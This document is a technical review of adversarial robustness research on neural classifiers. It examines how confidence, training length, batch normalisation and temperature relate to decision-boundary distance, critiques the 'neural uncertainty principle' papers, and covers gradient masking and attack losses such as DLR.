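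SplineCam drawings of the MNIST network show that, during the second fall, large linear pieces form around the training images while many small ones gather along the decision boundary, where the output is steepest. Suppose the margin stays at 6 for the first 0.9 units from an image to the boundary, then drops to zero over the last 0.1. The steepness at the boundary is 60, but the boundary is still a full unit from the image. A network can therefore become both steeper at the boundary and more robust around its images.

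### Whether the late gain is real

An output like the one in this example is also hard to attack with gradients because it is flat near the image. High confidence makes the problem worse. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class networks for voting data that often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 after training. Rounding caused zero gradients during attacks on two of the architectures. Attacks on a third became less effective at some larger budgets, although a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A modified loss based on differences between logits overcame the problem.

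Humayun and colleagues also checked their finding with AutoAttack and again saw robustness rise. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack as their main test in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. It includes gradient attacks on the usual cross-entropy loss, an attack with a logit-based loss and, for images, a random search that doesn't use gradients. Robustness still increased late in training for several architectures, so Fahradyan and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't cause the effect.

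Their evidence is convincing for small changes to the image but doesn't cover the larger budgets in the earlier paper. Their CIFAR-10 budget was 0.0025, less than one 8-bit step if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a twelfth of the smallest PGD budget Humayun and colleagues used. They also ran the gradient-based attacks for only ten steps. Even so, a small vision transformer with 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept its prediction on only 39.8% of attacked images. The MNIST result is stronger because they used a budget of 0.03. The claim that accuracy under attack nearly caught up with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 still depends mainly on PGD.

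Fahradyan and colleagues trace the larger linear pieces to massive activations, a few values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest. Such a value can push a neuron's input so far from zero that small changes to the image don't switch the neuron on or off. When they set the four largest activations in the vision transformer to zero, the share of predictions that survived attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations hardly changed it. But zeroing the four largest also cut accuracy on unattacked images to 59.4%, so some of the drop in robustness could come from general damage to the network.

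Following the earlier setup, they trained their MNIST network with squared error, which pulls the outputs towards fixed targets. The late gain in robustness on MNIST therefore doesn't depend on a loss that keeps falling as the logits grow.

### Why the two trends can differ

Training length could explain much of the disagreement with Mickisch and colleagues. The MNIST network of Humayun and colleagues, trained in batches of 200, made only five updates per epoch, so its robustness began to rise only after about 2,000 epochs of a 20,000-epoch run. A study of 40 epochs could easily end before such a change.

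The difference is less clear when training is measured in updates. On Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, 40 epochs with batches of 100 would take 24,000 updates, more than the 10,000 after which the other networks began to improve. Mickisch and colleagues don't state their batch size. They say the decline continued when they trained for longer, but not how much longer. Humayun and colleagues found that more training data made robustness appear earlier, so using the full MNIST dataset shouldn't have delayed it.

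The measurements also differ. Accuracy at a fixed budget depends only on the number of correctly classified images whose boundary distance exceeds that budget, while an average depends on every distance. If five images at a distance of 0.02 move to 0.04 while five others move from 0.20 to 0.10, accuracy at a budget of 0.03 rises from 50% to 100%, although the average distance falls from 0.11 to 0.07. No published experiment seems to apply both measurements to the same long training runs, so it isn't clear how much this difference matters in practice.

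Delayed robustness also depends on the network's architecture. Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each neuron using statistics from the current batch. When they added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. They argue that batch normalisation keeps the edges of linear pieces close to the training data. Most successful image classifiers use batch normalisation, so delayed robustness may be uncommon in practice. Fahradyan and colleagues found that layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, did not prevent delayed robustness.

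*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), which contains Lyu and Li's theorem about the direction of the weights, also reports that longer training improved $\ell_2$ robustness on both training and test images. These runs adjusted the learning rate according to the loss. Ordinary training would probably progress much more slowly this late, since its updates shrink as confidence rises.

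### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the network trains directly on attacked images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps improving robustness on the training images but worsens it on the test images. They call this robust overfitting.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained against ten-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Other datasets gave the same pattern:

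| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Choosing the best epoch by its test results slightly exaggerates the loss of robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and using them to decide when to stop training. An 18-layer network stopped this way reached a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

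Smoother reductions in the learning rate still led to robust overfitting. Larger networks were more robust, but they also lost robustness late in training. Penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation helped somewhat, but none of them alone beat early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with extra images that a standard classifier had labelled, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

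Robust overfitting differs from the decline under standard training, where Mickisch and colleagues found similar distances for training and test images. Their adversarially trained networks may have shown no comparable gap because the reported training lasted only 40 epochs, whereas robustness in Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment peaked after epoch 100. We also can't tell from robust overfitting whether confidence is responsible, because Rice and colleagues measured error under attack, and a network that fits its training points too closely could lose robustness on new images for many reasons.

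### How fast the boundary moves

An average can stay level while the boundary approaches some images and retreats from others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore calculate the boundary's speed relative to each image. They start from the closest boundary point $\hat{x}$, where the true class's logit ties with the highest other logit. If $\theta'$ is the rate at which training changes the weights, the boundary distance changes at the rate

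$$s(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

The numerator is how fast the margin at $\hat{x}$ is changing, and the denominator is the steepness of the margin there. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, $q$ is 1. If a small update raises the margin at $\hat{x}$ by 0.2 and the steepness is 4, the boundary moves about 0.05 further from the image. Lowering the margin by 0.2 would move it about 0.05 closer.

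Whether the boundary moves closer to the image depends on the margin at the boundary point, not at the image. In the earlier example, where the margin rose from 2 to 6 and the steepness from 4 to 24, the boundary was originally 0.5 from the image. The margin at that old boundary point is now $6 - 24 \times 0.5 = -6$, so the point belongs to another class and the boundary has moved closer, even though the margin at the image has tripled.

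Xu and colleagues applied the formula to two partly trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The one with standard training had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The one with adversarial training had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They updated each network once with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 and used FAB to find the boundary point closest to each correctly classified image in the batch.

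Among the vulnerable images, those within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second had a negative speed, meaning that the update was bringing the boundary closer to them. This happened even though the update was computed from attacks on those same images. Robust training thus involves conflicts between individual images that an average would hide. But the speeds were measured on only one batch at each of two stages, so they don't show whether the same images keep losing distance over many epochs. FAB may also find a boundary point that is only locally the closest, and the speed then describes how that part of the boundary moves.

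Xu and colleagues then designed a training loss that prioritises the images closest to the boundary. They report fewer of these conflicts and better robustness at several budgets than with earlier defences.

### Measuring confidence and distance together

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to track both confidence and boundary distance in the same network from epoch to epoch. Fahradyan and colleagues follow robustness through training, but not confidence or distance. Paiton and colleagues measure distance in detail, but only in networks that had finished training. In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues suggested studying how calibration and boundary distance develop together. They noted that networks are usually highly confident even about images they misclassify, which are much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

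Recording both the logit margin and the distance to the boundary for the same images would show whether the boundary moves closer mainly to images whose confidence is rising, which a plot of distance alone can't show.

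## The uncertainty-relation studies of Zhang, Meng and colleagues

Zhang and Meng offer a general explanation of why accurate networks are vulnerable to attack. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, a particle with a narrow range of positions must have a wide range of momenta. They argue that a network's inputs and the gradients that attackers use obey the same inequality, and they call this principle "inevitable and universal". If they are right, no architecture or training method could remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

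Their paper belongs to a series. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already set out the idea in a preprint, *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*. The journal version (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the same title. A sequel with a revised inequality followed in 2026.

### The digit 8 at three epochs

The best-known picture comes from a three-layer convolutional network that Zhang and Meng trained on MNIST for 50 epochs. They reduced its feature space to two dimensions with t-SNE and shaded each region by predicted class. They also attacked every test digit with PGD, using four steps of size 0.025 and a budget of 0.1. They then plotted the region for the digit 8, which had the most connections to other classes, at epochs 1, 21 and 41, using deeper colour for higher confidence.

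In their reading, the "effective radius" of the shaded region shrinks until it roughly matches the correctly labelled 8s. Over the same epochs, the attacked points spread out and land further from it. They use the radii of the region and of the attacked points to illustrate the two quantities in their inequality, Δx and Δp.

Zhang and Meng don't explain in their paper's supplement how they shaded the regions or measured the radii, so they appear to have judged the effective radius by eye. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances or areas, so this judgement could easily be wrong. The fixed budget also limits any digit's movement in pixel space to 2.8 in the $\ell_2$ norm at every epoch.

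It is also unclear which attacked images the plots contain. According to the caption, the points represent "the adversarial predictions of the attacked images", which could mean attacked 8s, or attacked digits of any kind that the network then labels 8. In the second case, a wider cloud might only show that the network now mistakes more kinds of digit for an 8.

The shrinking region is easier to interpret. If the network at first labels many other digits as 8, the region has to shrink as it corrects these mistakes. This shrinkage reflects a gain in accuracy and would happen whether or not confidence rose.

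### The normalised loss

The inequality itself doesn't depend on the picture. Zhang and Meng fix a label $Y$, such as 8, and consider the loss $l$ that the network would have at every possible input $X$ if $Y$ were the correct label. They divide this loss by a constant so that its square integrates to 1:

$$\psi_Y(X) = \frac{l(f(X,\theta),Y)}{\sqrt{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \int l(f(X,\theta),Y)^2\,dX$$

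In quantum mechanics, the squared magnitude of a particle's wave function gives the probability density for finding the particle at each position. Zhang and Meng likewise treat $\psi_Y^2$ as a probability density over inputs. $\Delta x_i$ is the standard deviation of pixel $i$'s value under this density.

The other quantity, $\Delta p_i$, comes from the derivative of $\psi_Y$ with respect to the same pixel. Taken literally, the printed definition doesn't work. It applies the derivative twice and averages the result, which gives $-\int(\partial_i\psi_Y)^2\,dX$ if $\psi_Y$ vanishes at the edges of the input space. This is negative, so its square root isn't a real number. Quantum mechanics avoids the problem by including a factor of $-i$ in the momentum operator, which Zhang and Meng leave out. Restoring it gives

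$$\Delta p_i = \left(\int \left(\frac{\partial \psi_Y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 dX\right)^{1/2} = \left(\frac{\int (\partial l/\partial x_i)^2\,dX}{\int l^2\,dX}\right)^{1/2}$$

$\Delta p_i$ is essentially the root-mean-square input gradient of the normalised loss, and exactly equals it when the input region has a volume of 1, as it does if every pixel runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the loss by ten changes neither $\psi_Y$ nor $\Delta p_i$, because the definition divides by $\int l^2$. $\Delta p_i$ therefore measures how steep the loss is relative to its overall size.

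### Why the product is at least one half

The inequality follows from integration by parts. For a single pixel $x$ whose mean under the density is $\mu$,

$$\int \psi^2\,dx = \Big[(x-\mu)\psi^2\Big] - 2\int (x-\mu)\,\psi\,\psi'\,dx$$

The left side is 1 by definition. The square bracket stands for the difference between the values at the two ends of the range, and it is zero if $\psi$ fades away quickly enough at both ends. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the remaining integral:

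$$1 \le 2\left(\int (x-\mu)^2\psi^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}\left(\int (\psi')^2\,dx\right)^{1/2} = 2\,\Delta x\,\Delta p$$

Dividing by 2 gives $\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \frac{1}{2}$. With many pixels, the same argument works for each one separately.

Equality holds only when $\psi^2$ is a bell curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a $\Delta p$ of 2.5, and narrowing it to 0.1 raises $\Delta p$ to 5. The same mathematics applies to sound, where a short click contains a wider range of frequencies than a long note, a comparison Zhang and Meng also make.

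The proof uses nothing about networks, labels or training. The inequality holds for any sufficiently smooth function that falls to zero at the edges, so an untrained network with such a loss would satisfy it too. On its own, the inequality therefore can't explain why vulnerability changes from epoch to epoch. It only prevents both quantities from being very small at once, and where their product is well above one half, both can fall together.

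### What happens at the edges

A classifier's loss doesn't normally fade away at the edges of its domain. Pixel values have a lowest and a highest value, and a picture with one completely black or white pixel can have any loss at all. On a bounded range, the bracket in the derivation can remain. If its value is $B$, the argument proves only that

$$\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,|1-B|$$

For a constant loss on the interval from −1 to 1, $\psi^2$ is one half everywhere, so $B = 1$ and the guaranteed minimum is zero. The actual product is also zero, since $\Delta x$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$ and the gradient is zero. A classifier that ignores its input therefore violates the stated bound of one half.

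An unbounded domain doesn't solve the problem, because the loss would then have to be square-integrable ($\int l^2\,dX$ must be finite). In a footnote, Zhang and Meng argue that this is reasonable because one can leave out inputs whose loss exceeds some large constant. That isn't enough, since a loss that stays near 1 over a region of infinite volume still has an infinite integral. Restricting the inputs to a bounded region would fix this, but then the edges matter again.

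### A steeper loss around a fixed boundary

Even where the inequality holds, it implies a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only if $\Delta x$ measures inaccuracy and $\Delta p$ measures vulnerability. A small example, which isn't from any of the papers, shows that $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ can change a great deal while accuracy and vulnerability stay the same.

For example, a two-class network might take inputs $x$ between −1 and 1 and predict the positive class when $x$ is above zero. Its logits differ by $kx$, so the loss for the positive label is $\log(1+e^{-kx})$. Raising $k$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

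| $k$ | Confidence at $x = 0.5$ | Boundary distance at $x = 0.5$ | $\Delta x$ | $\Delta p$ | $\Delta x\,\Delta p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Towards infinity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.73 | 0.34 |

From top to bottom, $\Delta x$ falls by two thirds and $\Delta p$ rises from zero to $\sqrt{3}$, but as with any change of temperature, the boundary stays where it is and no input becomes easier to attack. Taking these numbers as measures of accuracy and vulnerability would lead to the wrong conclusion that the network had become much more accurate and much easier to attack. The product $\Delta x\,\Delta p$ stays below one half in every row because the loss doesn't vanish at −1.

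The example also shows a problem with reading $\Delta x$ as the size of a class region. $\Delta x$ shrinks even though the positive class occupies the same half of the interval throughout. This can happen because $\psi^2$ is largest inside the other class's region, where the loss for the positive label is largest. For the digit 8, the density is similarly concentrated on inputs to which the network assigns a very low probability of being an 8.

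Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 article that one has to read the density in reverse, because a high value means a high loss. They add that images near the boundaries are the most likely to be misclassified and so have larger squared losses. Losses aren't larger near the boundary when one label applies to every input. In the example with $k = 10$, the loss is 0.69 at the boundary and about 10 at $x = -1$, where the density is therefore roughly 200 times higher. Reading the density in reverse doesn't help, because the standard deviation of the high-loss area doesn't measure the size of the low-loss area.

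### Estimating the two quantities

For an image classifier, these integrals run over too many dimensions to compute directly (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10), so Zhang and Meng use one-dimensional slices. They begin with a base image made from average pixel values, pick one pixel at random, and vary it while the others stay fixed. Random sampling along this line gives estimates of $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta p_i$ for that pixel. They repeat this for other pixels and combine the results by adding the standard deviations and taking the square root of each sum.

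All the slices pass through the same average image, so the estimates don't measure the gradient at any test image. Changing one pixel may also hardly affect the loss. If the loss rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, then $\Delta x_i$ is about 0.29, $\Delta p_i$ is about 0.05, and their product is around 0.014. The supplement doesn't give the range of pixel values in the integrals, and this range matters a great deal when the loss is nearly flat.

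The combined estimates also have a different lower bound from the individual ones. If every pixel satisfied the inequality, the product for $n$ pixels would be at least $n/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71 for 100 pixels, so comparing the product with one half would be meaningless. Absolute values are necessary to tell whether a network is near the bound, although Zhang and Meng say that only the trends matter.

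They made these estimates over 50 epochs for the MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks, a four-layer convolutional network with about 65% accuracy and an eight-layer residual network with nearly 90%. For MNIST they used only the label 8, and for CIFAR-10 they averaged over all ten labels. Zhang and Meng report that $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ tend to move in opposite directions. The two quantities also do so in the fixed-boundary example, where vulnerability doesn't change, so this pattern is weak evidence for Zhang and Meng's explanation.

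The pattern was clearer when they integrated over features instead of pixels. For this version, they kept the trained layers that extract features and retrained the final classifier from random weights. The pixel estimates fluctuated more, which they attribute to the randomness of training, though noise in the sampling could also cause this. They expect more accurate calculations on larger networks to fit the theory better, but they haven't tested this.

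### Robust accuracy in the 2022 preprint

The accuracy measurements are more informative because they don't depend on the inequality. In the 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues used four steps of PGD to attack networks trained for different numbers of epochs, with perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One of the three MNIST networks, YGCNN, was a classifier that its author had shared on the website Kaggle.

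| MNIST network | Clean accuracy, epoch 1 | Clean accuracy, epoch 50 | Robust accuracy, epoch 1 | Robust accuracy, epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 97.31% | 98.72% | 41.44% | 53.74% |
| ResNet | 98.65% | 99.57% | 90.88% | 98.27% |
| YGCNN | 97.35% | 99.19% | 59.84% | 45.68% |

Clean accuracy improved for all three networks, but only YGCNN lost robustness. The residual network ended up the most accurate and the most robust. These figures contradict the claim that a network must become more vulnerable as it becomes more accurate. However, four-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

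The CIFAR-10 results fit the claim better. GoogleNet's robust accuracy fell from 10.64% after one epoch to 0.08% after 50. Clean accuracy generally rose with training on CIFAR-10, so a loss of clean accuracy can't explain the fall. Neither can gradient masking, which would have made the attack less successful. The result agrees with the shrinking boundary distances that Mickisch and colleagues measured. But the network already misclassified almost 90% of attacked images after its first epoch, so most of its vulnerability at this attack budget was present by then.

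### The reply that the bound is still far away

Zhang and colleagues explain the MNIST exceptions by noting that their inequality is only a lower bound. Until a network reaches it, both kinds of accuracy can improve, as they did for ConvNet and ResNet. Once the network is close to the bound, improving one must worsen the other, and they think this happened to YGCNN. Because the loss depends on the architecture and the dataset, a less accurate network can reach the bound before a more accurate one. They cite an earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet models in support.

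This reply is consistent with the mathematics, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues infer how close each network was to the bound from the accuracies they are trying to explain, so any combination of results would fit their explanation. They count YGCNN as close because its robust accuracy fell, and ResNet as further away because its robust accuracy rose.

A real test would measure $\Delta x\,\Delta p$ first and use it to predict which networks can still improve in both respects. The slice estimates can't do this, because their absolute values mean little. In the limitations of their 2025 article, Zhang and colleagues say that the bound depends on the dataset, the architecture and the course of training, and that it is intractable to compute for a modern deep network.

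Their formula gives the same bound, one half, for every normalised loss. The uncertainty product varies between networks, and it equals one half only if the normalised loss has the shape of a bell curve. A classifier's loss for the label 8 has almost the opposite shape, since it is low around the 8s and high around other digits. It would therefore be surprising if a trained network were close to the bound for every pixel.

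The test is feasible in one or two dimensions, where the integrals are easy to compute. But a product close to one half would confirm the trade-off between accuracies only with further evidence that accuracy improves when $\Delta x$ falls and that robustness worsens when $\Delta p$ rises, and neither happens in the fixed-boundary example.

### An attempt to undo the attack

Zhang and colleagues also tried to build a network that violated the supposed limit. FGSM raises the loss, so taking the same step in the opposite direction lowers it and moves an image further into its correct region. They took this reversed step 200 times for each training image and recorded the total change. Adding these changes to the training images made the network's classification of them more accurate and more robust.

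The method needs the true label, which isn't available for a test image. The researchers therefore trained a second network, Pix2Pix, to predict the total change from the image alone. At test time, Pix2Pix adds its predicted change to the image, and the original classifier labels the result. The researchers used PGD to attack the two networks together.

On MNIST, with classifiers from epoch 50, the results varied widely:

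| Classifier | Clean accuracy alone | Clean accuracy with Pix2Pix | Robust accuracy alone | Robust accuracy with Pix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 98.72% | 99.25% | 53.74% | 98.00% |
| ResNet | 99.57% | 89.85% | 98.27% | 51.03% |
| YGCNN | 99.19% | 98.29% | 45.68% | 67.73% |

On CIFAR-10, both accuracies of the combined network fell as the original classifier trained longer. Zhang and colleagues take Pix2Pix's failures as evidence for an uncertainty principle, arguing that Pix2Pix would otherwise have succeeded.

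This conclusion doesn't follow. Predicting the right change for every test image requires moving each one towards its true class, which is at least as hard as classifying it. Pix2Pix's failure at this task could have many causes, including its architecture, its training and the amount of data. ConvNet's large gain also needs checking, because putting another network in front of a classifier can weaken the gradients that PGD uses.

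Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation that requires no uncertainty principle, based on the finding that neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns before fine detail. They found that the first reverse step contained more fine detail for more accurate classifiers, which would make the changes harder for Pix2Pix to reproduce. Other experiments could test this explanation's claim about training.

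### Six attacks in the 2025 article

For the journal version, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network, a residual network and GoogleNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three exceeded 98% clean accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the four-layer network reached about 60% and the other two nearly 90%. The team measured robust accuracy over the epochs under six attacks: FGSM, a one-step version of it aimed at a chosen class, two attacks that repeat such steps, PGD, and SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels. One of the two repeated-step attacks targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

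They report that clean accuracy generally rose with training while robust accuracy fell, by around 10–15% on MNIST and 30–50% on CIFAR-10. Their six attacks provide broader evidence than the preprint's single attack, but five of them take signed steps along the gradient of the loss, so they aren't six independent checks. The article also describes the general trend across all the attacks, which could hide exceptions like the preprint's MNIST ResNet.

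Zhang, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks on the features inside a residual network, and robust accuracy fell more steeply. They take this as support for the theory, since they expect features to be more independent of one another than pixels are. But the scale of the features can change during training, so a fixed attack budget may not be equally severe at every epoch.

### The two-dimensional example

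To explain $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$ intuitively, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on points spread evenly over a plane and labelled by the sign of their first coordinate. They trained for 500 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. During training, the loss became steeper around the boundary, $\Delta x$ fell and $\Delta p$ rose. Test accuracy increased while robust accuracy gradually decreased.

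This resembles the fixed-boundary example, except for the loss of robustness. But in such a task, an accurate classifier can also be as robust as possible. Suppose the first coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The attacker can move both a point at 0.05 and a point at −0.15 with the same second coordinate to −0.05, so no classifier can label both correctly under every allowed change. The same is true of every pair of points 0.2 apart on opposite sides of zero, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 90%. The correct boundary reaches exactly 90% because the attacker can cause errors only on points within 0.1 of it.

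Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict in this task. Apart from sampling error, a measured fall in robust accuracy must mean that the attack missed some vulnerable points at early epochs or that the boundary later became less robust. For example, the boundary could classify more points correctly overall but bend closer to others. The loss might also become steeper in either case, but that alone can't lower the true robust accuracy if the boundary doesn't move.

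### Tests on language

Zhang and colleagues also attacked TinyLlama, a small open-source language model, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They added changes of amplitude 0.01 to the vectors that represent the words of each question. Random changes of that size reduced accuracy much less than FGSM changes did. Gradient attacks reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on a four-option science test (25%) and a two-option pronoun test (50%).

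This confirms that attack direction matters in a language model too. But such a difference already follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up. The test also doesn't track the model through training or measure the terms of the inequality.

In another experiment, the team compared inputs with gradients directly. They trained networks to classify English and Chinese words as positive, negative or neutral, over 1,000 epochs and with ten random seeds. Representing each word by 2, 8 or 32 numbers gave accuracies of 58.33%, 93.33% and 99.67%, respectively. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each word's vector and its loss gradient. This similarity is zero when the two are perpendicular. It was close to zero for correctly classified words, while misclassified words showed a stronger relationship in the more accurate networks.

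Zhang and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a network should fail on inputs that share features with their gradients. The prediction doesn't follow from the inequality, which limits two spreads but doesn't determine whether a particular input lines up with its gradient. The networks are also hard to compare because the length of the vectors changed along with the accuracy. At 99.67% accuracy, only about one word in 300 is misclassified, so the average for misclassified words may depend on very few of them.

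Zhang and colleagues accept in their limitations that architecture, optimisation and quirks of the dataset may also affect vulnerability. This is weaker than their main conclusion that vulnerability is fundamentally due to sharp boundaries between classes.

### The 2026 version

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, revise the theory. They now use complex numbers, as quantum mechanics does, and define

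$$\psi_c(x) = \frac{|\mathcal{L}_c(x)|}{\sqrt{\beta_c}}\;e^{i\mathcal{L}_c(x)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss under condition $c$, such as the true label. The squared size of $\psi_c$ is the same density as before, but the loss also sets its phase, the angle of the complex number. With the usual factor of $-i$ in the derivative, this repairs the sign problem. It also adds the spread of the loss gradient itself to $\Delta p$, so the quantity is closer to what an attacker uses.

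The new inequality takes account of any correlation $\rho$ between the input and the gradient along a chosen direction. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta m^\star\,\Delta p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \Delta m^\star = \Delta x\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The inputs and gradients form a tilted cloud when plotted against each other, and $\Delta m^\star$ is the smallest spread one can get by adding a multiple of the gradient to the input. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8, for example, $\Delta m^\star$ is 0.6 times $\Delta x$. Zhang, Meng and colleagues argue that training squeezes difficult images into a thin layer near the boundary, which lowers $\Delta m^\star$ and forces $\Delta p$ up.

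The new phase doesn't remove the problem at the edges, because a constant loss on a bounded interval still has zero derivative, which makes both $\Delta p$ and the product zero. Zhang and colleagues say that in practice they average over a dataset instead of integrating over all inputs. This gives more weight to difficult images, as they intend, but the proof depends on integrating over a continuous space and doesn't automatically apply to a weighted average of separate images.

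They also propose a measure for single images, the absolute cosine between the pixel values and the loss gradient. It takes one backward pass through the network, and they report that high values mark images that are misclassified or easy to attack. The measure may be useful as a predictor, but it depends on which brightness counts as zero. For a two-pixel image with values of 1 and 0 and a gradient with components of 0 and 1, the cosine is 0. Subtracting 0.5 from both pixels, and adjusting the first layer's biases so that the network behaves exactly as before, raises the absolute cosine to 0.71 but leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged.

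The paper's interventions provide a more direct test than the earlier measurements. ConjMask hides the parts of each training image where the product of pixel value and gradient is large, and LogitReg adds a penalty on the logits. Zhang and colleagues report better robustness without adversarial training. They present LogitReg as a complement to ConjMask against attacks based on class scores, so ConjMask alone may mainly weaken the cross-entropy gradient. Even a gain that held up under strong attacks wouldn't by itself confirm the uncertainty relation, because hiding influential pixels could teach a network to rely on more of the image.

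## Experiments that change confidence directly

Changing the temperature of a trained classifier changes its confidence without moving its decision boundary, so it is the cleanest way to test the effect of confidence alone. Interventions during training, such as softer labels or smaller weights, are less clean because they also change the features and decision boundary the network learns.

### Temperature changed after training

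Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, changed confidence directly in text classifiers. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They ran it at normal, very high and very low temperatures. Their attacks included pwws, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Text attacks have no pixel budget, so they used the default limits of a standard software library.

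| Temperature | Average confidence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pwws | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.08% | 88.96% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Very high | 50.00% | 88.96% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Very low | 99.98% | 88.96% | 59.29% | 65.60% |

All three versions of the classifier assign the same label to any given review, so exactly the same edits fool them. The very low temperature seems to triple robustness because the attacks search for edits that change the predicted probability. When that probability is close to 1 or to 0.5 for almost every text, most edits hardly change it, so the search has little information to guide it.

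An attacker can get around this by making a copy of the classifier with a more ordinary temperature, attacking the copy, and using the resulting texts against the original. Raina and colleagues first chose the copy's temperature by calibrating it on held-out reviews. This lowered the overconfident version's accuracy to 20.45% under pwws and 21.64% under DeepWordBug, close to the normal version's figures. Calibration didn't work for the underconfident version, but searching for the temperature at which the attack did best lowered its accuracy to 20.86% and 21.98%.

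Confidence has no effect on a finished network's true vulnerability, although it can greatly affect measured vulnerability. The training that raises confidence could still move the decision boundary closer to the inputs.

In another of their experiments, rescaling the gradients to a standard size during training raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%. For a single two-class prediction, that would mean the logit margin rose from about 3.5 to 7.8. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 88.56%. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose to 53.03%, but calibration reduced it to 21.36%. Under all four attacks they tried, accuracy after calibration was within about a point of the original classifier's. Training therefore produced much larger margins here with no sign of greater vulnerability.

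### Gradient masking and how to detect it

The misleading figures for the low-temperature classifier result from gradient masking. In image classifiers, this usually happens because the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero at high confidence.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero, so 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 had very little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more successful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied an adversarially trained network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The accuracy measured with PGD changed considerably, although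 the scaling did not change which class the network predicted for any given input.

Sometimes the attacker has to enlarge the logits instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defence that looked robust under ordinary PGD but was less robust against an attack that multiplied the logits by ten before softmax.

More steps or random restarts help when an attack has stopped too early, but not much when the gradient is exactly zero, because the image doesn't move and the next step fails in the same way. Replacing the cross-entropy loss is a better check. According to *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Carlini and Wagner noticed that cross-entropy attacks fail against networks with large logits, and proposed maximising the highest wrong logit minus the true class's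 logit. This loss avoids softmax, but it still depends on the scale of the logits and can fail when they are exceptionally large.

Croce and Hein remove the scale by dividing by another gap between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

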